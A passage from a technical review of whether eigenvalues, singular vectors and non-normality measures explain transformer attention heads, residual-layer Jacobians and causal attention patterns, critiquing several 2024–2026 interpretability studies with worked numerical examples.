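| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE, a quarter of dimensions | 0.50 | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | RoPE, all dimensions | 0.33 | 79 |

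Complex eigenvalues add information in all three RoPE models. The added correlation is also positive in three of the other four, but Li attributes much of this to small differences among heads that barely attend to the previous token. When only the strongest previous-token heads are compared, the RoPE models separate completely from the others. This separation has a 1 in 35 probability of arising by chance, the lowest possible with seven models, so the result needs testing on more model families.

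Under RoPE, the strongest previous-token heads have an imaginary share near the random value of 0.61, while the typical head has fallen to between 0.40 and 0.45. The previous-token heads have therefore kept roughly as much rotation as a random matrix has, and the other heads have lost some of theirs. Without the random baseline, a reader could easily mistake the previous-token heads' high rank for a sign that training had added rotation.

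RoPE also inserts a rotation between W_Q and W_K that depends on the distance between the query and key tokens, so the eigenvalues of W_QᵀW_K describe the score only at distance zero.

### What happens when the directed part is removed

Li removed either the symmetric or the antisymmetric part of the QK matrix from one GPT-2 head at a time. The resulting increases in loss, summed over all 144 heads, were 2.60 for the symmetric part and 0.39 for the antisymmetric part. On general text, removing the antisymmetric part from any single head had little effect on the loss.

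On repeated sequences, a few heads depended heavily on their antisymmetric part. Removing it from one induction head raised the loss from 0.21 to 1.77, and removing it from the main previous-token head raised the loss by about half. No spectral measure predicted which heads would be affected this way. The most affected induction head belongs to a class that is symmetric on average, so a tendency of the class may not hold for an individual head.

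In the RoPE models, Li removed the part of the score that distinguishes attending a given distance back from attending the same distance forward. The removal had its largest effect in one of each model's two strongest previous-token heads. In Pythia-410m, for example, it raised the loss on repeated sequences from 0.52 to 2.24. In at least 92% of each model's heads, the removal had almost no effect, and these included several heads that attend strongly to the previous token. The rotation therefore matters in particular heads, but finding it in a head doesn't show that the head is important.

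### Training without the usual eigenvalues

To test whether the task itself requires these directed parts, Li trained two-layer models from scratch with penalties that almost eliminated a chosen part of the QK calculation. Each training sequence had its own random rule for which token follows which, so the models had to learn induction instead of memorising common pairs. Li ran each condition from five random starting points.

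Every restricted version learned the task as well as the unrestricted models did, but more slowly. With learned positions, forcing the QK matrices to be symmetric increased the average time to learn induction from 600 steps to 1,740. With RoPE, the same restriction made learning about 1.7 times slower, and removing the direction-dependent part of the score made it about 1.4 times slower.

The restricted models attended to the previous token in other ways. With learned positions, a symmetric matrix can favour neighbouring positions on both sides, and the causal mask then leaves only the previous one. With RoPE, W_QᵀW_K can be fully symmetric while the rotation applied between W_Qᵀ and W_K provides the direction. The eigenvalues of W_QᵀW_K are then all real, which suggests undirected attention, but the head still attends to the previous token.

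The models were small and the task was artificial, so the delays might differ in a large language model. The experiments still show that induction requires neither complex eigenvalues nor an antisymmetric QK matrix. Li's title refers to this result, that the spectrum is a trace of the solution training happened to find.

Training records from two Pythia models support the same view. All heads started at the random baseline, and the rotational pattern appeared at the same time as attention to the previous token. Before then, Li could not reliably tell from the spectrum which head would come to attend to the previous token.

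### Reading singular vectors instead

Singular vectors avoid the copying test's main problem because they can describe a head that reads one pattern and writes another. The singular value decomposition splits an OV matrix into terms σuvᵀ, each of which reads the pattern v, multiplies the signal by σ and writes the pattern u. The v patterns are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u patterns, even if the matrix is non-normal.

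For M, the largest singular value is 5.46 and the second is 0.37, so the first term of the singular value decomposition describes most of what the head does. That term reads the pattern (−0.40, 0.91) and writes the pattern (0.58, 0.82). Attending to the second token therefore raises both scores, and attending to the first lowers both. The eigenvalues, 1 and 2, don't show this. The two patterns are about 59 degrees apart, so the head copies only partially.

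The difference is even larger for a head that connects two unrelated features. Suppose a QK matrix has the form uvᵀ, so that a token with feature u attends to tokens with feature v. If u and v are perpendicular, every eigenvalue is zero, but the singular vectors still identify both features, and the nonzero singular value gives the strength of the connection.

Millidge and Black found that singular vectors of transformer weights often correspond to recognisable groups of words but, as Li notes, they reported that the method fails on QK matrices. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) had more success in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, where they trained a small model whose features they could observe directly. When they taught a head to attend from one chosen feature to another, its leading singular vectors aligned with those two features. They prove that the alignment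 is exact if the features spread evenly in all directions. If the features are correlated, the singular vectors are distorted versions of them.

The features in real models are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested alignment indirectly. If alignment holds, a few singular vectors should account for most of a head's attention to a given token. They found evidence of this in GPT-2 and Pythia, which supports the method but does not confirm what any particular vector means.

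Singular vectors can also show that a head has too many functions for one label. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) reports automatic descriptions of the top three singular vectors of every head in Llama 3.2-1B. One head has a vector related to Halloween and others that locate positions in the text. A single copying statistic would average over these functions.

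If two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can mix their singular vectors, so only the plane they span is reliable. Singular vectors are also perpendicular by construction, while a model may store more features than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap. A convincing word list for a singular vector is therefore a hypothesis to test by intervention. *Beyond Components* (2025) reports such a test, in which scaling and swapping individual singular directions changed which gendered pronoun a model predicted.

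## What do eigenvalues say about signals passing through a residual network's layers?

A transformer applies a different matrix at every layer, so no single set of eigenvalues describes the path from input to output. Each layer's eigenvalues can be a very poor guide to the layers' combined effect. The skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, makes each layer look closer to normal but doesn't remove this problem.

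### Multiplying different matrices

As the example with A showed, alternating a matrix with its transpose can amplify signals even if all the eigenvalues of both are smaller than 1 in magnitude. Let B be the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5). B and its transpose Bᵀ each have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, but the product BBᵀ has an eigenvalue of about 4.49. If both matrices were normal with 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, their product would shrink every vector to a quarter of its length.

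The difference grows quickly with depth. A stack of 32 copies of B shrinks every input by a factor of more than 30 million. A stack of the same depth that alternates between B and Bᵀ has the same eigenvalues at every layer, but it can enlarge an input by a factor of 27 billion. In B the second component feeds into the first, and in Bᵀ the first feeds into the second, so when they alternate, each layer amplifies the component that the previous layer enlarged.

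A rotation can also turn B's output back toward the direction that B amplifies. A quarter turn is normal and preserves length, but if one follows each copy of B, the two layers together have an eigenvalue of about 1.87, so some signals nearly double every two layers.

Atmospheric scientists encountered this problem in flows that change over time. Farrell and Ioannou (1996), in *Generalized stability theory part II*, showed that transient growth in a non-normal system can persist and become a lasting instability when the system itself changes. *On the Practical Impact of Local Linear Instabilities in Entropy-Stable Schemes* (2026) warns against judging a fluid simulation by its eigenvalues at single moments, because the eigenvectors may rotate between those moments.

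When layers are normal, their eigenvalues can instead overestimate how much signals grow. Suppose layers alternate between diagonal matrices with entries (2, 0.1) and (0.1, 2). Every layer has an eigenvalue of 2, but every signal shrinks fivefold over two layers. Farrell and Ioannou (1999), in *Perturbation Growth and Structure in Time Dependent Flows*, use the singular values of the product of all the matrices, which rank disturbances by how much they grow from start to finish.

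### What the skip connection changes

Let M be the Jacobian of what a layer adds to the residual stream, so that the whole layer has the Jacobian I + M. The identity cancels out of the test for normality:

(I + M)(I + M)ᵀ − (I + M)ᵀ(I + M) = MMᵀ − MᵀM.

The skip connection leaves the eigenvectors and the feedforward part of the Schur form unchanged, so it never makes a non-normal layer normal. The Henrici departure usually falls, because the identity adds to the matrix's total size and the feedforward part becomes a smaller share of it.

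For example, let M have rows (−0.01, 0.2) and (0, −0.02). Its Henrici departure is 0.99. The layer I + M has a departure of only 0.14, eigenvalues of 0.99 and 0.98, and an operator norm of 1.09. But 32 such layers can make an input 4.1 times as long, whereas 32 normal layers with the same eigenvalues would shrink every input by at least 27.5%.

Smaller steps don't reduce the total amplification if the number of layers grows in proportion. Dividing M by 10 lowers each layer's departure to 0.014, but 320 of these layers together still amplify a signal about fourfold.

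*Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) studies networks that predict a physical system by repeatedly adding a small change to its state. It justifies using eigenvalues by arguing that each step's Jacobian is normal to first order in the step size. This is true, because the mismatch MMᵀ − MᵀM shrinks with the square of the step size. However, the growth in one step is a first-order quantity, and eigenvalues can give the wrong value for it. In the example, the eigenvalues indicate decay of 1% or 2% per layer, but some inputs grow by 9%. With steps a tenth as large, both figures are about a tenth as large, so the eigenvalues still indicate decay when some inputs grow.

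### Jacobians of three language models

Fernando and Guitchounts made the most detailed measurements of these matrices in large language models. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, which have 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, and Gemma 4 E4B, which has 42 layers and 2,560 dimensions. For each layer, they averaged the Jacobians computed at 1,000 states from Wikipedia text. For OLMo, they repeated this at the start of pretraining, partway through and at the end, which let them compare the trained network with an untrained one of the same architecture.

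In Llama, the Henrici departure fell from 0.91 in early layers to 0.47 in late ones. The table gives the average "self-alignment" for early, middle and late layers. This is the overlap between the 64 input directions that a layer amplifies most and the 64 output directions it maps them to. It is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace and about 0.02 for random subspaces.

| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
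|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

Fernando and Guitchounts describe this as a gradient from rotation in the early layers to near-symmetry in the late ones. Most of the gradient appears to come from the skip connection. When they subtracted the identity from Llama's Jacobians, self-alignment stayed below about 0.20 at every depth. The remainder's size relative to the whole Jacobian fell from 0.96 to 0.52.

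Subtracting the identity doesn't change the feedforward part, so dividing the Henrici departure by this ratio gives the departure of M alone. If the extreme values come from the same layers, the result is about 0.94 in early layers and 0.91 in late ones. M is therefore about equally non-normal throughout the network, but the identity is a larger part of the total in late layers.

The same effect probably explains the untrained OLMo's high self-alignment. If M is small, a layer barely changes the direction of any input, so self-alignment is close to 1 however non-normal M is. In the two-dimensional example above, the overlap between the most amplified direction and its output is 0.99. Training may have lowered OLMo's self-alignment mainly by making each layer's contribution larger.

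### Rotation and non-normality

Llama's early layers are far from pure rotations, although Fernando and Guitchounts call them "near-pure rotators". A pure rotation is normal, so its Henrici departure is 0, and its singular values are all equal. In these layers, the departure is as high as 0.91, and the largest singular value is about a million times the smallest.

The confusion comes partly from the self-alignment measure. The claim that it equals 1 for normal matrices is correct if the 64th and 65th singular values differ. A rotation is normal, but all its singular values are equal, so its leading 64 directions are arbitrary and the measure can take almost any value. When the singular values do differ, low self-alignment shows that a layer's leading input directions differ from its leading output directions, which is a form of non-normality.

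The 98% of eigenvalues that come in complex pairs are also cited as evidence of rotation, but they don't show that training created it, because this share is close to what chance would produce. An n × n matrix of independent Gaussian entries has about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues on average. For n = 4,096 that is 51, so nearly 99% are complex. Adding the identity doesn't change which eigenvalues are real. The sizes of the angles could still show that training created rotation.

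### A bottleneck through depth

To follow a disturbance through the network, Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the layer Jacobians together. They summarised the product by its effective rank. If pᵢ is the share of the i-th squared singular value in the total, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

A matrix with m equal singular values and the rest zero has an effective rank of m. Llama's last layer alone had an effective rank of about 436, but the product of all 32 layers had an effective rank of 6.7. The effective rank of Gemma's full product was 5.9.

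Effective rank doesn't support the conclusion that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the end, because it also falls when one direction grows and the others stay the same. A matrix with one singular value of 100 and 99 singular values of 1 has an effective rank of 1.1, although it doesn't shrink any direction. A low effective rank shows that a few directions dominate the final disturbance, but it doesn't limit how many features a model can carry from input to output, especially since later layers may respond to small differences.

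In OLMo, the effective rank of the full product fell about eightfold during training, from about 326 to 42. The true drop may be larger, because Fernando and Guitchounts kept only 512 singular values when multiplying OLMo's layers, which capped the effective rank at 512. They describe the trained value as two orders of magnitude below initialization, but that compares it with the untrained network's last layer alone, which had an effective rank of about 4,006.

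### Removing the feedforward part

Their main experiment tests whether this bottleneck comes from the eigenvalues or from the feedforward part. They put each averaged Jacobian in Schur form, multiplied only its feedforward part by a number c, and recomputed the product. Setting c = 0 makes every layer normal without changing its eigenvalues.

| Model | Removed (c = 0) | As trained (c = 1) | Doubled (c = 2) |
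|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo, trained | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

Removing the feedforward part raised the effective rank about sixfold in all three models but made little difference in the untrained OLMo. Restoring it increased the overall size of the trained products by several orders of magnitude without changing any layer's eigenvalues. Those eigenvalues alone are therefore not enough to predict how much these products amplify signals.

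Fernando and Guitchounts attribute the bottleneck to the feedforward part, "not the spectrum", but their own figures for Llama and Gemma contradict this. Without the feedforward part, Llama's effective rank is still only 45 out of 4,096, about a 90-fold reduction. The feedforward part reduces it by a further factor of 6.4.

Normal layers can easily produce such a bottleneck. If two components of a signal start out equal and every layer multiplies one by 1.1 and the other by 0.9, the first is about 600 times as large as the second after 32 layers.

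They then repeated the experiment on the Jacobians without the identity, adding it back after changing the feedforward part. This is mathematically the same experiment, since the identity doesn't affect the feedforward part, but they interpret the similar results as evidence that the skip connection doesn't cause the bottleneck. Llama's recovery was 6.4-fold in one version and 7.7-fold in the other, possibly because the software listed the eigenvalues in a different order, which changes the normal matrix that remains at c = 0. If so, the gap indicates how much the result depends on that arbitrary order.

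In one random control, replacing each feedforward part with a Gaussian matrix of the same total size gave an effective rank of 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo, so size alone doesn't create the bottleneck. A second control kept the Schur form's eigenvalues and feedforward entries but gave each layer a random basis. The effective rank was then 16.5 in Llama and 305 in OLMo, so OLMo's bottleneck depends heavily on how the layers' bases line up, while Llama's mostly doesn't.

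A Gaussian matrix spreads its effect over thousands of directions, though, while a trained layer may concentrate it in a few. As with Hannagan's comparison, a fairer control would keep the singular values of each layer's contribution and randomise only their directions. The control matters because products of random matrices tend towards low rank anyway. In *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026) studied random layers with no skip connections and with random gates that switch off some units. They proved that the leading singular values of the product grow or shrink at different exponential rates, so the ratios between them increase with depth even before training.

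The experiment also used only the multiplied Jacobians. Fernando and Guitchounts did not run a language model with its feedforward parts removed, so they have not shown that the model's predictions depend on those parts. Dräger, by contrast, measured how deletions in small recurrent networks affected performance on the task.

### Averages and single tokens

The eigenvalues in this study belong to averaged Jacobians, and an average can have eigenvalues unlike those of any of the matrices averaged. The average of B and Bᵀ has rows (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5). Its eigenvalues are 1.5 and −0.5, although the only eigenvalue of B and Bᵀ is 0.5. The average is also symmetric, and therefore normal, while B and Bᵀ each have a Henrici departure of 0.94. Each text has its own Jacobians, so the product of the averaged Jacobians may not resemble the product for any actual text.

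A second limitation is that Fernando and Guitchounts took the state of the last token in a passage and passed it through each layer without the other tokens. When only one token is present, attention gives it a weight of 1 whatever the queries and keys are, so the Jacobian doesn't include the effect of changes in where the model attends. In real text, a head may give the current token a small weight and read mostly from others. The single-token calculation then overstates the head's effect on the token's own state and leaves out everything that passes between tokens.

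Fernando and Guitchounts also looked for a link between amplification and correlated activity among units. They grouped units of the residual stream into communities with correlated activity, then compared units whose connections span several communities with units connected mainly within one. Changes to the spanning units had significantly larger effects in 24 of 32 layers in the trained OLMo and in none of the untrained network's layers. In Gemma, changes to the spanning units had significantly larger effects in only 4 of 42 layers and significantly smaller effects in 13, mostly early and middle layers with low self-alignment.

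These results concern individual coordinates, so unlike the Henrici departure they depend on the axes that training happened to use.

### Layers that read and write the same directions

In *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) studied more than 30 language models on real prompts with many tokens. They computed M, the Jacobian minus the identity, and compared its leading singular vectors across layers. In trained models, different layers tended to have similar leading input directions and similar leading output directions. This "coupling" increased during training and correlated with benchmark scores (R² = 0.8).

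Fernando and Guitchounts found almost no alignment between neighbouring layers, but they compared the directions that one layer writes with those that the next layer reads. Layers can lack this alignment and still be coupled. Suppose all 32 layers have M = 0.1uvᵀ, where u and v have length 1, so that every layer reads v and writes u. The layers are then perfectly coupled whatever the angle between u and v. If u and v are the same, the growth compounds and reaches a factor of 21. If they are perpendicular, every eigenvalue is 1 and each layer adds the same amount, so the growth reaches only a factor of 3.5.

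To explain how representations develop, Aubry and colleagues also assume that each layer's output directions are the same as its input directions. This assumption makes M symmetric, and therefore normal, and predicts exponential growth. Llama's layers have low self-alignment when the identity is excluded, which suggests that the assumption is often wrong, though the two studies computed their Jacobians in different contexts.

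This explanation has another problem. Aubry and colleagues found that the residual stream's length grows roughly exponentially with depth in most of the models, and they model this growth by multiplying the state itself by I + M. But a Jacobian describes small changes to a state, which may behave quite differently from the state. If an attention or MLP sublayer normalises its input, doubling the state's length barely changes what the sublayer adds. The sublayer's Jacobian therefore maps the state to approximately zero, so the linear model predicts almost no growth.

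### Other linear descriptions of a layer

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) uses a different matrix that does reproduce the state. This matrix is a "detached" Jacobian, computed with the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of each activation function held at their values for the current input. Multiplying it by the input gives the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million.

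The function x/|x| shows how a detached Jacobian differs from the true one. At x = 2, the output is 1. The detached Jacobian treats |x| as a constant, which gives a slope of 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 reproduces the output. The true slope is 0, because a small change to x doesn't change the output. A detached Jacobian can therefore show how a particular output arises, but not how a disturbance grows. Golden notes that the detached Jacobian can be extremely different at a nearby input.

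For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the leading singular vectors in later layers corresponded to words such as "bridge" and "Golden". The dimensionality of the cumulative matrix fell steadily with depth. Fernando and Guitchounts call the similarity between this decline and their bottleneck strong evidence that the narrowing is real. The similarity is encouraging, but the two matrices measure different things, so a low rank in one doesn't confirm a low rank in the other.

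In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) examined vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches. They averaged the states of each type of token, scaled every average to length 1, and fitted a single rank-10 matrix to all the layer-to-layer steps. The matrix's eigenvalues lay just inside the unit circle, which they interpret as weak contraction.

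Scaling every state to length 1 removes any growth in length before the fit, so eigenvalues near 1 are unsurprising. The fit also describes the average path through the network, and disturbances can move a state off that path in directions that don't appear in the averages.

Jacobs and colleagues tested disturbances directly by adding small random vectors to the states. On average, the disturbed paths moved back towards the original ones, although late disturbances to the token that summarises the image had a larger effect. A random vector in a space of many dimensions has only a small component in any particular direction, so the test is good evidence about typical noise but could miss a few directions that the network amplifies strongly.

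In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) also fitted matrices to states, one for each layer, and found alternating compression and expansion in models that generate text. According to Fernando and Guitchounts, these matrices account for only about 62% of the output of deeper layers.

### Measuring the whole stack

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, avoided several of these problems by measuring the whole stack directly, including the effects of tokens on one another, on contexts of 16 tokens. Farid tested two small models, Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-160M (12 layers), at several stages of training, and estimated the largest singular value of the Jacobian for each layer and for the whole stack, averaging over eight prompts.

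Training made individual layers much more sensitive. In Pythia-70M, the typical layer's largest stretch, relative to the growth of the residual stream, rose from a factor of about 2 to a factor of about 10. The stretch of the whole stack changed far less. Farid divides the logarithm of the stack's stretch by the sum of the logarithms of the layers' stretches. This ratio is 1 if the direction each layer amplifies most comes out aligned with the direction the next layer amplifies most. During training, it fell from 0.67 to 0.36 in the smaller model and from 0.52 to 0.22 in the larger one.

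These figures imply that the six layers of the trained Pythia-70M can together stretch a disturbance to about 1,000 times its original size. Multiplying the layers' separate maximum stretches would give a factor of more than 100 million. Analyzing each layer separately can therefore greatly overstate growth if it uses singular values, or fail to show any growth if it uses eigenvalues. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to products of attention patterns alone.

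## Do the eigenvalues of attention patterns describe how tokens mix over depth?

In a transformer that reads text from left to right, the eigenvalues of an attention pattern show only how much each token attends to itself. They don't show which other tokens it attends to, so they are a poor guide to how tokens mix.

### Triangular patterns

For a text of n tokens, a head's attention pattern is an n-by-n matrix A. Row i holds the weights that token i gives to itself and to earlier tokens, and each row sums to 1. Multiplying A by a vector with one number per token replaces each token's number with a weighted average of the numbers for the tokens it attends to.

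A causal mask stops tokens from attending to later ones, so every entry of the attention matrix above the diagonal is zero. The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries. The first token can attend only to itself, so one eigenvalue is always 1. The table shows three idealised attention heads applied to three tokens.

| Each token attends to | Rows of the pattern | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
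| The previous token | (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| The first token | (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Itself | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 1, 1, 1 |

The previous-token head passes information along the text and the first-token head does not, but they have the same eigenvalues.

Attention heads very commonly put most of their attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that 78% of the heads in the largest Llama 3.1 model give this token an average weight of at least 0.8, compared with 46% in the smallest model.

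*Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) treats attending to the first token (the sink pattern) and each token attending to itself (the diagonal pattern) as two ways for a head to stop tokens from communicating. The sink works because the first token usually contributes almost nothing to the head's output. The two patterns have similar purposes, but their eigenvalues are as different as possible.

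Causal attention patterns are triangular, and a triangular matrix is normal only if it is diagonal. The only normal causal pattern is therefore the identity, so any head that moves information between tokens is non-normal. Much of this non-normality comes from the mask. An unmasked head that attends equally to every token has a symmetric pattern, which is normal. When the mask is applied, token i gives weight 1/i to each token it can see, and the eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Li and Yao (2026) note in *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* that the squared entries of this masked pattern sum to roughly log n, while the squared eigenvalues sum to at most 1.65. For 512 tokens, the pattern's Henrici departure is 0.87.

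### Equal attention over many layers

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, gives an exact formula for repeating this equal-attention pattern. After k layers, the first token's share of the last token's value is

1 − C(n−1, 1)/2ᵏ + C(n−1, 2)/3ᵏ − … ± 1/nᵏ,

where C(n−1, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n − 1. Each term is one mode, which decays according to its eigenvalue. With 20 tokens and one layer, the share is 1/20, but some terms are larger than 9,000. As in the two-by-two examples, huge modes cancel to leave a small result.

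After 12 layers, the first token's share is 0.9956, and the other tokens together account for 0.0044. The slowest-decaying mode has an eigenvalue of 1/2, and (1/2)¹² is about 0.00024. Because that mode starts with a weight of 19, the eigenvalue alone gives an estimate of the other tokens' share that is about 18 times too small.

The first token also dominates when attention is uneven. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that in a stack of causal attention layers without skip connections, every token's value converges exponentially with depth to one that depends only on the first token. They assumed bounded weights but nothing about the content of the text.

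Some eigenvalue readings are therefore of little use in a causal model. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) treats an attention pattern as the transition matrix of a Markov chain, ranks tokens by the chain's steady state, and weights heads by the matrix's second-largest eigenvalue. Under a causal mask, the steady state always puts all its weight on the first token, and the second-largest eigenvalue is just the largest attention weight from any later token to itself.

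In *Mind the Gap*, Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024) study random attention without a mask. They show that every eigenvalue except the largest shrinks as the text gets longer, which makes tokens more alike. They also prove that the singular values shrink at the same rate, so their conclusion doesn't depend on eigenvalues alone.

### Removing what the mask forces

The most direct test on trained models is *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, a July 2026 companion to Li's study of QK weights. Li preregistered the question, the experiment to decide it and the rule for judging the result. The study covers every attention head in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B on 128-token texts.

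Li first asked what the Kreiss constant of a causal pattern A measures. If no token after the first attends only to itself, the powers of A approach the matrix P whose rows are all (1, 0, …, 0), which gives every token the first token's value. The norm of P is √n, because P maps (1, 0, …, 0), which has length 1, to (1, 1, …, 1), which has length √n. Li proves that the Kreiss constant of A is then at least √n.

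The Kreiss constant cannot be larger than √n either. Each row of any power of A contains non-negative weights that sum to 1, so the squared entries in all n rows sum to at most n, and no power has a norm above √n. The Kreiss constant cannot exceed the largest of these norms. It is therefore √128, or about 11.3, for every pattern in the study, trained or random, so it contains no information about training.

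Li therefore subtracts P and studies the remainder, R = A − P. Multiplying the tokens' values by R gives the difference between each token's new value and the first token's value. This subtraction also works across layers. If A and B are two causal patterns, then AP = P, PB = P and PP = P, so

(A − P)(B − P) = AB − P − P + P = AB − P.

The product of the remainders is exactly what is left of the differences between tokens after all the layers.

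The mask can still make the remainder non-normal, so Li compares each pattern with a null model that shuffles each row's weights among the tokens the mask allows. The shuffle preserves how concentrated each row is but removes the learned choice of tokens.

### Sinks and routing heads

Most trained heads have a lower Kreiss constant than their shuffled versions, once P has been subtracted from both.

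| | GPT-2 | Pythia-410m | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads tested | 144 | 384 | 1,024 |
| Significantly below the null model | 125 | 330 | 1,021 |
| Significantly above the null model | 12 | 38 | 2 |
| Median ratio to the null model | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

The lowest Kreiss constants belong to heads that attend almost entirely to the first token. Some are 1.0, the same as for a stable normal matrix. Li concludes that attention sinks act as "transient dampers".

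This conclusion follows largely from subtracting P. If every later token gives the first token a weight of b, the first column of R has length (1 − b)√(n − 1). The norm of R is between 1 and 1.41 times this length, wherever the remaining attention goes. For 128 tokens, the lower limit is 11.3 when b is 0 and 1.1 when b is 0.9. A strong sink therefore has a small R by definition, and shuffling makes R larger by moving weight away from the first token.

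Li found that in 202 of the 213 Pythia-410m heads that became strongly damped sinks during training, the sink appeared before the damping or at the same time. The same arithmetic makes this finding less surprising.

Heads that attend to the previous token tend to score higher relative to the null model, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.60. They also tend to attend less to the first token, with correlations of similar size but opposite sign. GPT-2's clearest previous-token head has a Kreiss constant of 9.6, but its shuffled versions reach 9.1, so most of that value comes from concentrating attention on one token. The head's pseudospectrum differs more clearly from the null model's. It forms a ring near the unit circle, as expected of a delay line, although most of the head's eigenvalues are near zero.

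Induction heads mostly attend to the first token on ordinary text. When a repeated random sequence activated them in GPT-2, their Kreiss constants rose from 1.0–1.6 to 2.0–2.8. The increase relative to the null model correlated with how strongly a head performs induction, at 0.43 in GPT-2 and 0.44 in Pythia but only 0.18 in Llama. A head's weights are the same for both kinds of text, so analyzing the weights alone cannot reveal this change.

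In two GPT-2 heads, the norm of the remainder's powers grows before it decays, peaking at the 19th power in one head and the 64th in the other. The larger peak is 15.9. Both heads amplify the difference between the first two tokens and spread it almost evenly over the rest of the text. The eigenvalues are mostly near zero, and Li says they do not show this growth.

However, at least one eigenvalue must be close to 1. The largest possible norm for 128 tokens is √254, or 15.94, so at the peak almost every later token must carry the second token's value. This can happen after 64 steps only if the second token attends almost entirely to itself. The second token's eigenvalue would show that its value persists but would not show whether it spreads to later tokens.

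The growth also requires applying one head's pattern dozens of times. GPT-2 has 12 layers and uses each head once, so it never reaches either peak.

### Products over depth

Li studied how tokens mix across actual layers by averaging the patterns of all the heads in each layer and multiplying the layers' remainders. The norm of the product measures the largest surviving difference between tokens. The eigenvalue estimate is the product of the remainders' spectral radii.

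| Model (layers) | Surviving difference | Eigenvalue estimate | Estimate too small by | Average error per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (12) | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 29 million | 4.2 times |
| Pythia-410m (24) | 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7.4 million | 1.9 times |
| Llama-3-8B (32) | 9.7 × 10⁻²² | 7.5 × 10⁻³³ | 130 billion | 2.2 times |

Differences between tokens last longer than the eigenvalues suggest because information can pass through several tokens before reaching the first. The error is modest in a single layer but compounds over successive layers. In a stack of 12 perfect previous-token layers, token 20 ends up with the original value of token 8, even though every eigenvalue of every remainder is zero.

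Li's estimate multiplies the layers' spectral radii, and the spectral radius of the layers' product cannot exceed it because the matrices are triangular. Their product is also triangular, and each of its diagonal entries is the product of the layers' entries at the same position. Li calls the estimate a heuristic because, for matrices in general, it can fall below the product's spectral radius, as earlier examples showed. Here, using the product's exact eigenvalues would leave the gap the same or make it larger.

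The null models give weaker support than the study's abstract suggests. The abstract describes the error as absent in matched null models, which is roughly true for GPT-2, where the eigenvalue estimate for shuffled patterns is too small by a factor of 4.8. But the estimate is too large by a factor of about 1,300 for shuffled Pythia patterns and about 17 million for shuffled Llama patterns. Eigenvalues therefore fail for these two models' shuffled patterns too, but in the opposite direction from the trained patterns, where differences between tokens last longer than the estimate predicts.

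### Restoring the skip connection

The surviving differences in the table are too small to matter in practice, especially in Llama. Both the measurement and the eigenvalue estimate imply that attention alone would make every token a copy of the first. Real transformers avoid this partly through skip connections, as *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) explains.

Li repeated the GPT-2 calculation with equal weights for attention and the skip connection, replacing each pattern A with (I + A)/2. The surviving difference rose to 0.41, and the gap between it and the eigenvalue estimate fell from a factor of 29 million to a factor of about 300.

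Both numbers are hard to interpret because the measure compares every token with the first. Changing only the first token's value changes all 127 comparisons. A stack that never mixed tokens would score 11.3 on this measure, while its eigenvalues would give 1, so part of the gap can arise without any mixing.

By the same reasoning, a score of 0.41 means only about 3% of a typical token's weight remains on tokens other than the first. The model with equal weights is still close to collapse, although Li takes the score as a sign that skip connections prevent it.

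Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested this kind of model against trained networks. They measured how strongly a small change to each input token affected the probability of the predicted next word, and compared the results with three predictions. The error is the average distance that the predicted influence would have to move to match the measured influence, as a share of the text's length.

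| Assumption about skip connections | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.62 |
| Same weight as attention | 0.60 |
| Weight measured in each layer | 0.09 |

Equal weighting was barely better than omitting skip connections. The networks had between 28 and 80 layers, so equal weighting may work better for GPT-2, which has 12. Still, the result suggests that neither of Li's calculations describes how much tokens influence one another in a large model. Li did not calculate the gap with measured weights, but it could be much smaller than 300, because the gap approaches 11.3 as the skip connection's weight approaches 1.

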